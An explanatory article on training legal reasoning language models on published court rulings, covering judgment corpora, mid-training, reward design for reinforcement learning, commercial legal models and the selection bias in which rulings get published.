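# Training legal reasoning models on published court rulings, and the risks involved

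## Court rulings and the language models trained on them

A court ruling is a court's written decision and the reasons for it. Many courts publish their rulings, and libraries, nonprofits and universities have gathered millions of them into machine-readable collections called judgment corpora. Developers train language models on these corpora to find relevant law, predict how a case will end or write legal analysis. A legal reasoning model is a language model trained to write out such analysis step by step before it answers.

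Rulings are attractive training material because each one pairs a real dispute with an expert's worked answer. *One Law, Many Languages* (Stern, Vishvaksenan and colleagues, 2023) estimates that paying privately for expert-made data on the scale of the Swiss rulings would cost billions of dollars. But judges wrote these texts to settle disputes between particular people, and a model trained on them also learns things other than law.

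### The parts of a ruling

Here is a short criminal case, invented for illustration, in which an appeal court reviews a prison sentence.

| Part | Text of the invented ruling |
|---|---|
| Parties | The State against Tomas Verrin, aged 34, of 8 Mill Lane, Ostrey. |
| Procedure | In March the district court convicted Verrin of theft and sentenced him to fourteen months in prison. Verrin appeals against the sentence. |
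| Facts | On 3 November Verrin, a night porter at Ostrey's only hospital, took a colleague's keys from a locker and drove off in her car. Police arrested him the next morning and he confessed that day. He has one earlier conviction for theft. |
| Reasons | The penal code allows up to three years for theft. The earlier conviction counts against Verrin. The district court gave his confession no weight, although this court held in State v. Amsel that a confession on the day of arrest calls for a shorter sentence. |
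| Outcome | The court allows the appeal and sets the sentence at eleven months. |

The layout of a ruling varies by country. Swiss rulings, as Stern and colleagues describe them, open with the date, judges and parties, then give the facts, the legal considerations and a short list of binding orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides the reasons in a common-law ruling more finely, into the disputed question of law, the reasoning about it and the holding that resolves it. In Verrin's case, the question is whether a sentencing court must give credit for a same-day confession, and the holding is that it must.

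The facts section is the court's own summary rather than the evidence itself. In Switzerland a clerk usually drafts it under a judge's supervision, and it tends to become more general at each higher level of appeal.

### Why courts publish, and how much past rulings count

Publication is partly a matter of fair trial rights, since Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires courts to pronounce their judgments publicly. *Guidelines for the Online Publication of Judicial Decisions* (2024), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), adds that published reasons let people check a decision against the law and foresee the legal consequences of their actions. The guidelines set the objective that all courts publish all their decisions online, preferably in machine-readable formats, which would also make it easier to train models on them.

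Lawyers also need past rulings because some are precedents, meaning rulings on a disputed point of law that have authority over later cases. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts must follow precedents under a doctrine called stare decisis. A US federal trial judge, for example, must follow the appeals court for the circuit even when the judge thinks that court got the law wrong. Most rulings set no precedent, however, because the parties agree on the law and dispute only what happened.

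Only the holding of a ruling is binding, and courts rarely state their holdings explicitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable, but the holding could cover beverages, consumables, or anything that can injure someone if a manufacturer is careless. Both human readers and models have to work out its scope from the reasoning as a whole.

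Later courts can also distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the facts differ in a relevant way. Suppose the next defendant confesses on the day of arrest but withdraws the confession at trial. The court may hold that a same-day confession shortens the sentence unless the defendant withdraws it. This is permissible because the new holding keeps the old condition and adds another, and Verrin would still get his shorter sentence under it.

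Legal codes are the primary source of law in the world's civil-law countries, which number about 150. Precedents never bind a French court, as Eisenberg notes in *Legal Reasoning*, though courts in some code countries use a line of precedents to fill in a provision that is silent or very general. A long run of consistent rulings also carries persuasive weight in most civil-law systems. A model that misstates a French ruling therefore misstates how a court has read the code, rather than the law itself, as it would with a binding English ruling.

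Countries also differ on whether to name the people involved. According to *Court Decisions in Georgia* (Mendel, 2017), the United Kingdom and Ireland, which are common law countries, generally publish the parties' names in the interest of open justice, while the rest of Europe normally removes them to protect personal data. Outside Europe, whether a country uses common law or civil law is a poorer guide. China has a code-based system, as Germany does, but *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) found that Chinese courts, like US and Canadian courts, name the parties in ordinary civil cases, while German courts omit all identifying information.

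### What a language model is and how developers train one

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It computes these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model real text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. After training on enough rulings, a model given the words "sentences the defendant to eleven" will put most of its probability on "months" or "years". The same training teaches it which facts tend to precede a sentence of eleven months and which tend to precede one of thirty, without anyone writing a rule.

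Developers train language models in stages. The first, pretraining, uses the most text, much of it from the web. Very little of that text is law. *MultiLegalPile* (Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues, 2023) searched a large multilingual web crawl for legal references and found legal content in about one page in a thousand.

Mid-training is further training of a general model on a large body of specialist text, before developers teach it tasks. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and the final, task-focused phase, typically with less data than pretraining and more than the final phase. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as strengthening chosen abilities, such as mathematics or coding, while preserving general ones. Developers can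 add rulings in bulk at this stage. *PoliLegalLM* (2026) lists court rulings, with their facts, reasoning and outcomes, among the training text for a Chinese legal model. *LegalOne* (2026) mixes general text with the legal text so that the model forgets less of what it learned earlier.

*Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tests how much further training on court rulings helps ModernBERT, a type of small model that fills in hidden words instead of writing new text. The training data was 8.3 million US court opinions, about 13 billion words. The smaller version's average score on four legal tasks rose from 53.1 to 55.1, but recall of terms from the European Court of Human Rights fell. The benefit was modest and seems to have been tied to the country that produced the rulings. It may not carry over to the much larger models that write legal analysis.

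Supervised fine-tuning uses a smaller set of worked examples, each pairing a question with the answer the developers want. An example for a legal reasoning model might give Verrin's facts, followed by a step-by-step analysis that ends with the answer, eleven months. The model learns to produce similar answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. One such score, the outcome reward, depends on whether the model's final answer matches the court's decision. On Verrin's facts, an analysis that reached eleven months by bad reasoning would get the same outcome reward as one that reached it by good reasoning. Developers often combine the two methods. For example, *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies fine-tuning and then reinforcement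 learning to Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model.

In retrieval, software looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from, without changing the model's parameters. The model can therefore draw on a ruling from last week, and the user can open the source to check the answer. The software can still fetch the wrong ruling, and the model can still misread what it is given.

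### The main judgment corpora

The best-known US collection of court rulings is the Caselaw Access Project, for which the Harvard Law School Library and the startup Ravel Law digitized more than 40 million pages of court decisions between 2013 and 2018. The collection contains over 6.7 million cases from 360 years of legal history, according to the Library Innovation Lab's *Caselaw Access Project* page. The agreement with Ravel restricted access to the full text and bulk data until March 2024 (Library Innovation Lab, *Transitions for the Caselaw Access Project*, 2024).

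CourtListener is a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Lissner (2024), in *All the Case Law*, announced that CourtListener had absorbed the entire Harvard collection, so adding the two totals would count most rulings twice. Lissner put the Harvard collection at nearly nine million decisions, while the library's figure is 6.7 million cases, perhaps because one case can contain several opinions. CourtListener has kept growing, and Free Law Project's *CourtListener Research and Awareness Website* now reports over 10 million opinions. *common-pile/caselaw_access_project* (Willison, 2025) describes a dataset drawn from both sources that was used to train the Comma family of language models.

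MultiLegalPile covers more countries than any of the others and includes statutes and contracts as well as rulings. It also incorporates Pile of Law, a large English-language collection that keeps the courts' own privacy filtering. As a result, over half of the words in MultiLegalPile are English, although it covers 24 languages, and much of the English text is American.

The Swiss Rulings corpus contains decisions from the cantons and the Federal Supreme Court. That court alone handles roughly 7,000 cases a year and removes personal details before it publishes its rulings, as Niklaus, Mamié and colleagues (2023) explain in *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings*.

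Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built China's *CAIL2018* for a narrower purpose, legal judgment prediction, which means predicting the outcome of a case from a description of its facts. They took criminal rulings published by the Supreme People's Court and paired the facts of each with the law articles, the charge and the prison term. Their sample record gives the defendant's surname, Hu, but replaces the given name with a placeholder.

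| Corpus | Country | Size | Parties named? | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caselaw Access Project | United States | Over 6.7 million cases | Yes, as a rule | Library Innovation Lab |
| CourtListener | United States | Over 10 million opinions | Yes, as a rule | Free Law Project |
| MultiLegalPile | 17 jurisdictions | 689 GB, over half of it rulings | Varies by country | Niklaus and colleagues |
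| Swiss Rulings | Switzerland | 638,000 rulings | No | Stern and colleagues |
| CAIL2018 | China | 2,676,075 criminal cases | Surname only in the sample record | Xiao and colleagues |

Smaller national collections exist too. *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (2025) describes an open set of over 116,000 court and tribunal decisions. Its makers intend it partly for training models that widen access to justice.

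### Who uses the models, and what could go wrong

Law firms and company legal departments are an obvious market. Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise for Legal* (2026) announced that AI agents on Google's platform can look up rulings in CourtListener. In one suggested use, a litigation team asks for every circuit split on a doctrine, meaning every point on which US federal appeals courts disagree.

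Courts could also use these models. Stern and colleagues propose a system in which models route incoming complaints, find citations for judges and clerks, and help draft the reasons for decisions. Public defenders may prefer small models that run on their own machines. Stammbach and Henderson point out that material sent to a commercial model could lose its legal privilege, and defenders might then have to disclose it.

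All of these users face four risks, and Verrin's case can illustrate each of them. The first is inherited disparity. If courts have given longer sentences to some groups of defendants for the same conduct, a model that learns to predict sentences from past rulings may learn that pattern along with the law.

Another risk is exposing the people in the rulings. A court could delete Verrin's name and address but leave in "the night porter at Ostrey's only hospital", which is enough for a neighbor to recognize him and possibly enough for a model to identify him.

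Models may also learn unwarranted confidence from court rulings. The appeal court chose eleven months without qualification, although another panel might reasonably have chosen ten or twelve. A model trained on millions of such statements may adopt the same tone in cases where the answer is open.

The last risk is false authority. A model asked to support Verrin's appeal might cite a nonexistent ruling on same-day confessions, or a real ruling about something else.

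## How rulings become training data and rewards

A team centered on Tsinghua University released LegalOne, a family of Chinese legal reasoning models, in February 2026. Its report, also called *LegalOne*, describes the whole training process. The team started from Qwen3, a family of open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters), and trained versions with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It used rulings as text for the model to predict in mid-training, as raw material for worked examples in supervised fine-tuning, and as a source of correct answers in reinforcement learning.

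### Choosing text for mid-training

The team gathered about 100 billion tokens for mid-training, with general and legal text in a ratio of 4 to 6. The legal share included statutes, textbooks, academic papers and commentaries as well as rulings. The team favored documents from the past five years to limit outdated law. They also used a larger Qwen model to rephrase some texts and to spell out the arguments in textbooks and papers step by step.

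Other developers have used a much smaller share of legal text. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese legal model whose mid-training text was 80% general and 20% legal. The two teams used different base models and different amounts of text, so their results do not show which ratio is better.

The LegalOne team then filtered its text by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a document. For a document of N tokens,

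perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p over all tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If it gave every token a probability of one in thirty, the perplexity is 30, as though the model had been choosing among thirty equally likely tokens each time. Stock legal phrases score low and badly scanned pages score high. The team measured perplexity with a small Qwen model and discarded every document above 30, because many of those documents were noisy. The filter cannot tell a garbled ruling from a well-written one on an unusual subject, however, so it may also have removed some rare law.

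The team also used perplexity to order the training text. To absorb new material, a model needs larger parameter adjustments than it received at the end of its original training, but large adjustments on unfamiliar text can erase what it already knows. The team therefore starts with mostly familiar text. Under the published settings, about 97% of the text at the very start comes from the lowest-perplexity group, and this share falls to 20% as the adjustments reach full size. In a trial on a much smaller model, training on high-perplexity text alone caused forgetting that the team describes as irreversible.

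Mid-training helped the smallest model most. On JEC-QA, a set of questions from China's legal qualification exam, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 26.3 with fine-tuning alone and 39.8 with mid-training first. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 52.6 to 56.4. But the smallest model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, dropped from 62.6 to 49.0, while the largest model's barely changed. The team attributes the drop to the small model having too little capacity to hold both kinds of knowledge.

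### Writing out the reasoning

Judges write for other lawyers and leave out steps that a model would need to see. The ruling in Verrin's case, for example, mentions the same-day confession and gives a sentence of eleven months, but doesn't state how many months the confession took off. The LegalOne team therefore used a general-purpose model as a teacher, which writes examples for another model to learn from.

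Software first split each ruling into facts, reasoning and decision, and dropped the rulings that did not fit this pattern. The teacher then worked through each case in stages. For judgment prediction, it established the facts, identified the disputed issue, retrieved the relevant rules, applied them and drew a conclusion. At each stage, the software gave it procedures written by legal practitioners, along with statutes and precedents from a database.

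Next, a language model rewrote the result to remove direct citations and phrases such as "according to the reference materials", so that the reasoning would read as the model's own knowledge. The team worried that, because ordinary users do not supply reference materials, a model that had learned to rely on them might invent some. This concern is reasonable, but the rewriting also trains the model to state legal rules without showing where they come from, which leaves the reader with less to check.

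Finally, a grading model scored each example from 1 to 10 on several qualities, and the team discarded any example with a score below 7. The fine-tuning set had 500,000 examples, including general-purpose ones.

### Teachers that already know the outcome

A cheaper method is to show the teacher model the court's decision and ask it to explain how to reach it. Wu and colleagues gave ChatGPT the facts of each case, the charges from the judgment and a list of steps to follow. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Unilaw-R1*, using exam questions instead of rulings. They mostly kept explanations in which the teacher had reached the right answer unaided. For a tenth of the questions it got wrong, they gave a second model the correct answer and asked only for an explanation.

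Telling the teacher model the outcome guarantees that every example ends correctly, but the explanation may be a rationalization. A teacher told that Verrin received eleven months can write a fluent argument for that sentence, but it could probably argue just as fluently for the district court's fourteen months if given that outcome instead.

*JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) presents Juris Policy Optimization, a training method for Chinese criminal cases. The method breaks each case into four steps: extract the facts, find the statute that covers them, determine the charge under that statute, and set a sentence for that charge. A teacher model with access to both the facts and the judgment wrote a four-step explanation for each of nearly 240,000 cases.

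The researchers concede that these explanations "may be post-hoc". In early experiments, an unconstrained teacher model wrote explanations that started from the answer, so they required it to work forward from the facts. They then ran a counterfactual test on 500 cases, comparing each model's answers before and after legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The model trained on forward explanations changed its answer in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained on the unconstrained ones.

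Forward explanations are clearly better, but the test measures whether the answer responds to the facts. A model could pass it by going straight from drug quantity to sentence and writing out steps that played no part in the answer. One of the paper's worked examples is a reason for caution. A man pushed his neighbor during an argument over drainage pipes and broke the neighbor's leg, and the court sentenced him to twelve months. The model output predicts ten months and gives the man's voluntary surrender as one reason, but the facts as printed mention no surrender. The output still earned full marks for the statute and the charge, and 0.61 out of 1 for the sentence.

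### Scoring answers against the court's decision

Reinforcement learning for LegalOne used five tasks in order of difficulty. The model first recited statutes from memory, then listed the provisions that apply to a set of facts, then answered multiple-choice questions with sixteen options. The fourth task was legal judgment prediction, and the last was drafting documents such as indictments and judgments, which a separate model graded against a rubric.

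In the judgment prediction task, a grading model compares the answer with the court's decision. A predicted prison term earns a reward of 1 if it is within 10% of the real one and 0 otherwise. The team intended this margin to allow for judicial discretion, but it is narrow. For Verrin's eleven-month sentence, predictions of ten, eleven or twelve months all earn the full reward. The district court's fourteen months would earn nothing, even though a judge chose that sentence on the same facts.

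After all five tasks, the largest LegalOne model scored 62.4 on JEC-QA, compared with 44.6 for the standard Qwen3 model of the same size and 65.3 for Kimi-K2-thinking, a general model with a trillion parameters. These exam scores show that LegalOne picks correct options more often than the standard Qwen3 model, but they are weak evidence of the quality of its written analysis.

Cai and colleagues combine three scores into one reward for Unilaw-R1:

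reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

The reward used to train Unilaw-R1 combines scores for accuracy, format and legal validity. Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches the official one and 0 if it does not. Format is 1 if the reasoning and the answer appear in the right places. Legal validity is 0, 1 or 2, and comes from a language model that checks whether the reasoning agrees with the standard legal answer, applies a rule to the facts and follows legal citation style. The scores are weighted so that the maximum reward is 1.2. If the format is right, a wrong answer with flawless reasoning earns 0.3, while a correct answer with worthless reasoning earns 1.0. Unilaw-R1 beat the general model it was built on by an average of 6.6 points on two Chinese legal benchmarks, but its reward did little to favor good reasoning over a good guess.

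### Why a lucky guess earns as much as sound reasoning

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method Cai and colleagues used, turns rewards into parameter adjustments by comparing several answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the software computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

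Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting the size of each step.

Suppose a court imposed 36 months, and the model's four sampled answers are 24, 36, 36 and 60 months. If only an exact match counts, the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are −1, +1, +1 and −1.

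Suppose the model reached one of its two answers of 36 months by identifying the right statute and weighing the right factors, and the other by misreading the facts and choosing 36 because it is a common sentence for that charge. Both have an advantage of +1, so training reinforces the misreading as strongly as the sound analysis. The answer of 24 months may also have rested on careful reasoning that another judge would have accepted, but training discourages it as strongly as the answer of 60 months. The court's reason for choosing 36 months doesn't affect the calculation either, so a sentence that reflects a disparity is rewarded like any other.

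Over thousands of cases with widely varying outcomes, outcome rewards probably favor sound reasoning over guessing, because sound reasoning should reach the right answer more often. The argument is weaker when outcomes cluster, because a guess at the usual sentence will then often be close. In Kang and colleagues' dataset, half of the sentences are seven months or less.

### What process rewards repair

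A process reward scores the steps of an answer as well as its conclusion. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced one because an outcome reward gives no useful feedback when the prediction is right but the reasoning is wrong. The paper's method, MSR2, prompts the model to list the factors that bear on the sentence, such as the amount stolen or a confession. A grading model then checks whether the facts support each factor and scores the list from 0 to 1. The total reward is 0.8 × outcome + 0.2 × process.

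Kang and colleagues changed the outcome score too. Their sentence score gives partial credit, using the formula exp(−3 × error ÷ actual sentence), so a prediction close to the actual sentence scores higher than one far from it. The table applies both ideas to the four answers above, assuming that sound reasoning has a process score of 1 and unsound reasoning a score of 0. Each cell gives the reward, then the advantage.

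| Answer | Reasoning | Exact match only | Partial credit for near misses | Exact match plus process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Sound | 0; −1.00 | 0.37; −0.67 | 0.2; −0.73 |
| 36 months | Sound | 1; +1.00 | 1; +0.98 | 1.0; +1.21 |
| 36 months | Lucky guess | 1; +1.00 | 1; +0.98 | 0.8; +0.73 |
| 60 months | Unsound | 0; −1.00 | 0.14; −1.28 | 0; −1.21 |

Partial credit reduces the penalty on 24 months but doesn't separate the lucky guess from the other answer of 36 months. The process reward does separate them, but with these weights it changes only how strongly training reinforces each answer, not which answers it reinforces. The lucky guess still has a clearly positive advantage, and the careful answer of 24 months still has a negative one.

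The process reward produced a moderate measured improvement. After 120 training steps, MSR2 placed 38.4% of cases in the correct sentencing range with it and 35.5% without it. The grader is imperfect. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with those of three legal experts, though the experts agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.64.

JPO's full reward gives a weight of 0.75 to the legal result, 0.0625 to the presence of all four steps and 0.1875 to consistency between the steps. To measure consistency, the researchers compiled statistics from the training cases to estimate how well the facts fit the statute, whether the statute goes with the charge, and how typical the sentence is for that charge. Scoring typicality pulls the model toward average sentences, since an unusual sentence loses points even if the court imposed it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are only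 proxies for legal reasoning, and report correlations of 0.64 to 0.72 with expert ratings.

The next table gives their results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small general model, on recent Chinese criminal cases. The statute and charge columns are F1 scores, which fall when a model lists wrong items or omits right ones. The sentence column uses the partial-credit formula. In every column, 1 is a perfect score.

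| Training | Statute | Charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the general model | 0.451 | 0.382 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuning on four-step explanations | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.391 |
| Fine-tuning, then outcome reward only | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.454 |
| Fine-tuning, then full JPO | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, with no added training | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.512 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. JPO's extra rewards and a technique that puts more weight on legally important tokens mainly improved sentencing predictions. A model that missed every sentence by about 21% would score 0.536, so considerable error remains. The sentence score of a larger version with 7 billion parameters fell from 0.551 to 0.351 on cases with several defendants, which were absent from its training data.

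Expert ratings are better evidence about the reasoning because they don't depend on the reward formula. Three legal experts rated explanations for 800 cases without knowing which model had written each one. The models again had 7 billion parameters. The experts found the sentencing step satisfactory in 47% of cases after fine-tuning and 70% after JPO. Process rewards therefore seem to improve the written reasoning, but 30% of the sentencing explanations were still unsatisfactory.

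*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes a stricter kind of reward. A language model would translate legal rules into a programming language, and a separate program would check that each conclusion follows from the translated rules. This could work well for filing deadlines and tax calculations, where the law fixes a single answer. It could not determine Verrin's sentence, because the penal code lets the court choose any term up to three years. In cases like that, the program could only confirm that the argument covered every required factor. The checks can also miss a translation that misstates the statute.

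### Two commercial models

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, launched a model called Thomson in August 2026. Like LegalOne, it is built on an open-weight model. Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, names the base as Snowdon, from a laboratory the company runs jointly with Imperial College London. Snowdon is an adapted version of Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* explains that the researchers first weakened patterns inside the model that they associated with unwanted behavior, then trained it to prefer answers that followed a written constitution.

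Court rulings are only part of the training data for Thomson, a model from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* reports that the company and a partner selected 200 billion tokens from a pool of 19 trillion. About a third came from the company's own case law, news, regulatory filings, contracts and other documents. Another third were synthetic examples of professional tasks, and the rest was general material. The company has used less than 10% of its content so far. Lawyers also wrote rubrics for difficult research questions and spent thousands of hours choosing between pairs of model answers.

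LawNext reported from a company briefing that the project cost about $40 million over two years, including staff, and that the final training run cost $450,000. These figures are low compared with the cost of building a frontier model, but they exclude what Alibaba spent on the base model.

Harvey, a legal AI company, took a different approach with its model Tenet, also from 2026. It started from the open-weight model Kimi K3 and used reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated client matters. Each matter contains a folder of documents, a short request like one a law firm partner might write, and a rubric with an average of 50 criteria. A grading model checks the finished work against the rubric. The reward depends on the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect score. Training took two months on about 150 high-end chips. Tenet's reward therefore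 measures whether the work would satisfy an experienced lawyer and doesn't use court decisions. This avoids rewarding a lucky guess at an outcome, but the rubrics and the grader limit how good the model can become.

### Company claims and outside tests

Thomson's best-known result is a factuality score of 0.83, against 0.65 and 0.68 for two leading general models. The score measures the share of claims in an answer that the cited source supports. It comes from the company's own test, in which language models graded answers to 53 research questions written by in-house experts (Thomson Reuters, 2026). More importantly, Thomson could search Westlaw and the company's other legal content while the other two models had only the open web, so the result mixes the effect of training with that of better sources.

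A fairer comparison gives every model the same sources. LawNext describes one in which Thomson beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 when all three could use Thomson Reuters content. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* calls that lead narrow. The company's head of evaluations said that Thomson was "certainly not the leader yet" when the models had only the open web. In its launch statement, Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that training produces gains that access to content alone does not. The narrow lead is consistent with this claim, but the models also differ in many other ways. Comparing Thomson with its base model, with both connected to Westlaw, would test the claim more directly.

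There is little outside evidence for the results. SiliconANGLE noted at the launch that they had not yet received extensive independent validation. The launch statement quotes two academics. One tried the three models on corporate tax questions and found that all answered correctly, but preferred Thomson's responses. The other found Thomson's citations "generally competitive" with those of leading models on Canadian employment law. The company is releasing a smaller version that researchers can download, which should allow proper outside testing.

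Harvey's main results also come from its own benchmark. Tenet met every criterion on almost twice as many unseen tasks as Kimi K3, an increase of 9 percentage points, but its training tasks had the same structure as the test tasks. On a benchmark from Mercor, a company that supplies expert data, Harvey ran Tenet in Harvey's own software and compared its score with those Mercor had published for other models. The software alone raised the score of Kimi K3 without Harvey's training from 58.8% to 67.5%. Mercor independently ran a separate test on 100 tasks that Harvey never saw, though it had also helped build Harvey's training data.

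Harvey reports that training brought no clear improvement on the hard questions in a benchmark of professional reasoning in law and finance. Tenet scored 36.8% and Kimi K3 scored 36.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The training seems to have made the model better at completing long assignments, with little effect on its underlying legal reasoning.

### Training on rulings or looking them up

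A developer could skip this training and connect a strong general model to a database of rulings. Retrieval keeps the law current and gives the user a source to check, whereas a trained model keeps what it learned until someone retrains it. When China adopted its Civil Code, for example, Wu and colleagues had to replace outdated legal terms throughout their training examples, and they added retrieval to LuWen partly to keep up with later changes. General models also improve so quickly that a specialized one can soon fall behind. Thomson Reuters has changed its base model about half a dozen times, and built a training process it could repeat on each new one.

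The argument for training is that some legal knowledge is not in any one document. No statute or ruling states how much a confession usually reduces a theft sentence in a given court, but a model can learn this from thousands of cases. A small trained model can also be much cheaper to run. Kang and colleagues estimate that theirs costs $0.16 per thousand cases, compared with $9.70 for GPT-5.2.

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they tested several methods on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had to place Chinese criminal cases in one of ten sentencing ranges. On CJO22, a set of cases that no method used for training, the model chose the correct range 22.7% of the time when it reasoned unaided, 29.0% with retrieval and 37.6% with fine-tuning. MSR2, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the model when and where to search, reached 44.3%.

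Training clearly beat retrieval here, but even the best method was wrong more than half the time. An untrained Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 37.3%, about the same as the small fine-tuned one, so a larger general model can make up for a lack of legal training. On held-out cases from CAIL2018, the Chinese dataset that supplied the training cases, a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 42.1%, slightly above the fine-tuned model's 41.8%. Much of what fine-tuning taught may therefore have been associations between a case's wording and the sentence imposed. The classifier's score dropped to 33.2% on CJO22.

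Sentencing prediction is also the kind of task where training helps most, because the answer depends on how courts usually behave. Legal research depends on particular authorities, so access to the right sources probably matters more than training. Thomson's results also suggest this, since it did much worse relative to its rivals when it had only the open web.

The two approaches also work well together, as one of Chen and colleagues' cases shows. A man in Hunan province defrauded someone of 50,000 yuan. The national statute sets a sentence of three to ten years if the amount is "huge", but provincial guidelines define that amount. The model trained with MSR2 looked up both the statute and the Hunan guidelines and found that 50,000 yuan qualified. It then considered the man's confession and the victim's forgiveness and predicted three years, which was the court's sentence. An older system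 that retrieved only statutes and similar cases missed the guideline and recommended one to two years.

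## What published rulings leave out

A corpus of court judgments contains only disputes that reached a court and ended in a written decision that was published online. Most disputes drop out before that point, and they tend to differ from the ones that remain. This creates selection bias, the error of generalizing from a sample when the way cases entered it is related to the question being studied.

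Suppose 100 tenants ask for their deposits back. Landlords pay 80 of them at once because the tenants are clearly right. The other 20 go to court, and 10 win. A model trained on the rulings would learn that tenants get their deposits back half the time, although 90% of them do.

### How disputes drop out

Verrin's theft could have ended at several points without a published ruling. For example, his colleague might have recovered her car and never called the police. Disputes like that leave no court file, so researchers cannot count them from court records.

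The prosecutor might also have dropped the case. Figures from China show how much can depend on this decision. Prosecutors there charged 1.404 million people in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's annual work report, *最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026). The Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026) reports that courts acquitted 294 people that year and let prosecutors withdraw charges against another 1,235. That is about one acquittal for every 4,800 people charged, although some of the 294 were probably charged in earlier years.

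Chinese prosecutors may be dropping nearly all their weak cases, or courts may rarely reject the cases prosecutors bring. The rulings are not enough to determine which, because they don't include the dropped cases. A model trained on these rulings could predict a conviction for any set of facts and almost always be right, but it would be of little use to a prosecutor deciding whether the evidence justifies a charge.

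In the United States, many criminal cases end in a plea bargain, in which the defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence. The Supreme Court noted in Missouri v. Frye (2012) that guilty pleas accounted for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions. A plea produces a conviction and a sentence, but usually no written opinion on whether the evidence proved guilt.

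Civil disputes often settle. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts across 12 US states. Of these cases, 34% settled, plaintiffs won 22%, and plaintiffs lost the other 44%, which includes dismissals on procedural grounds. Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers (2009) had estimated that about two-thirds of civil cases settled in two federal districts. Part of the difference may come from the mix of cases, since settlement rates vary widely between types of dispute. Court records also often make it hard to tell how a case ended.

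A well-known model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein (1984) explains which disputes go to trial. Each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, and they fail to settle if

(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × amount at stake > what both sides together would save by settling

Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $10,000. If the plaintiff estimates its chance of winning at 70% and the defendant estimates it at 40%, the plaintiff will not accept less than $60,000 and the defendant will not pay more than $50,000, so they go to trial. If the estimates are 60% and 50%, any payment between $50,000 and $60,000 suits both sides better than a trial.

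The two sides are most likely to disagree this much when the case is close, so a model trained on trial rulings learns mostly from uncertain disputes and from few clear ones. The data from Lera and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. Settlement was most common among cases of intermediate predictability, whereas under the simple theory it should be most common among the most predictable. Perhaps the most one-sided cases end in a dismissal or a default judgment before anyone negotiates. State courts, for example, handle large numbers of routine claims by companies against people without lawyers.

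Even a full trial may leave little text to train on. US juries give verdicts without reasons, and judges decide many motions in a line or two.

### Decided but unpublished

German courts issue about 1.5 million rulings a year and publish fewer than 3% of them, mostly from the higher courts (Evert 2024, *Deep text anonymisation for German legal documents*). The main obstacle is the cost of removing personal details by hand.

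The few percent of rulings that courts publish are not a random sample. Germany's highest courts have held that courts must publish rulings that are worth publishing, according to a working group of the country's freedom-of-information commissioners (Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit, 2026). This standard favors rulings that decide a new point of law over routine ones. First-instance rulings, which discuss the facts of a case, are scarce, though Evert considers them the most useful data for legal technology.

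Appeals do not make up for this, because whole fields of German law now rarely reach the higher regional courts or the Federal Court of Justice (Heese, 2021). Lawyers are often unsure how the law applies even to common situations that lower courts have probably decided many times in much the same way. A model trained on the published rulings would give similarly uncertain answers or, worse, guess.

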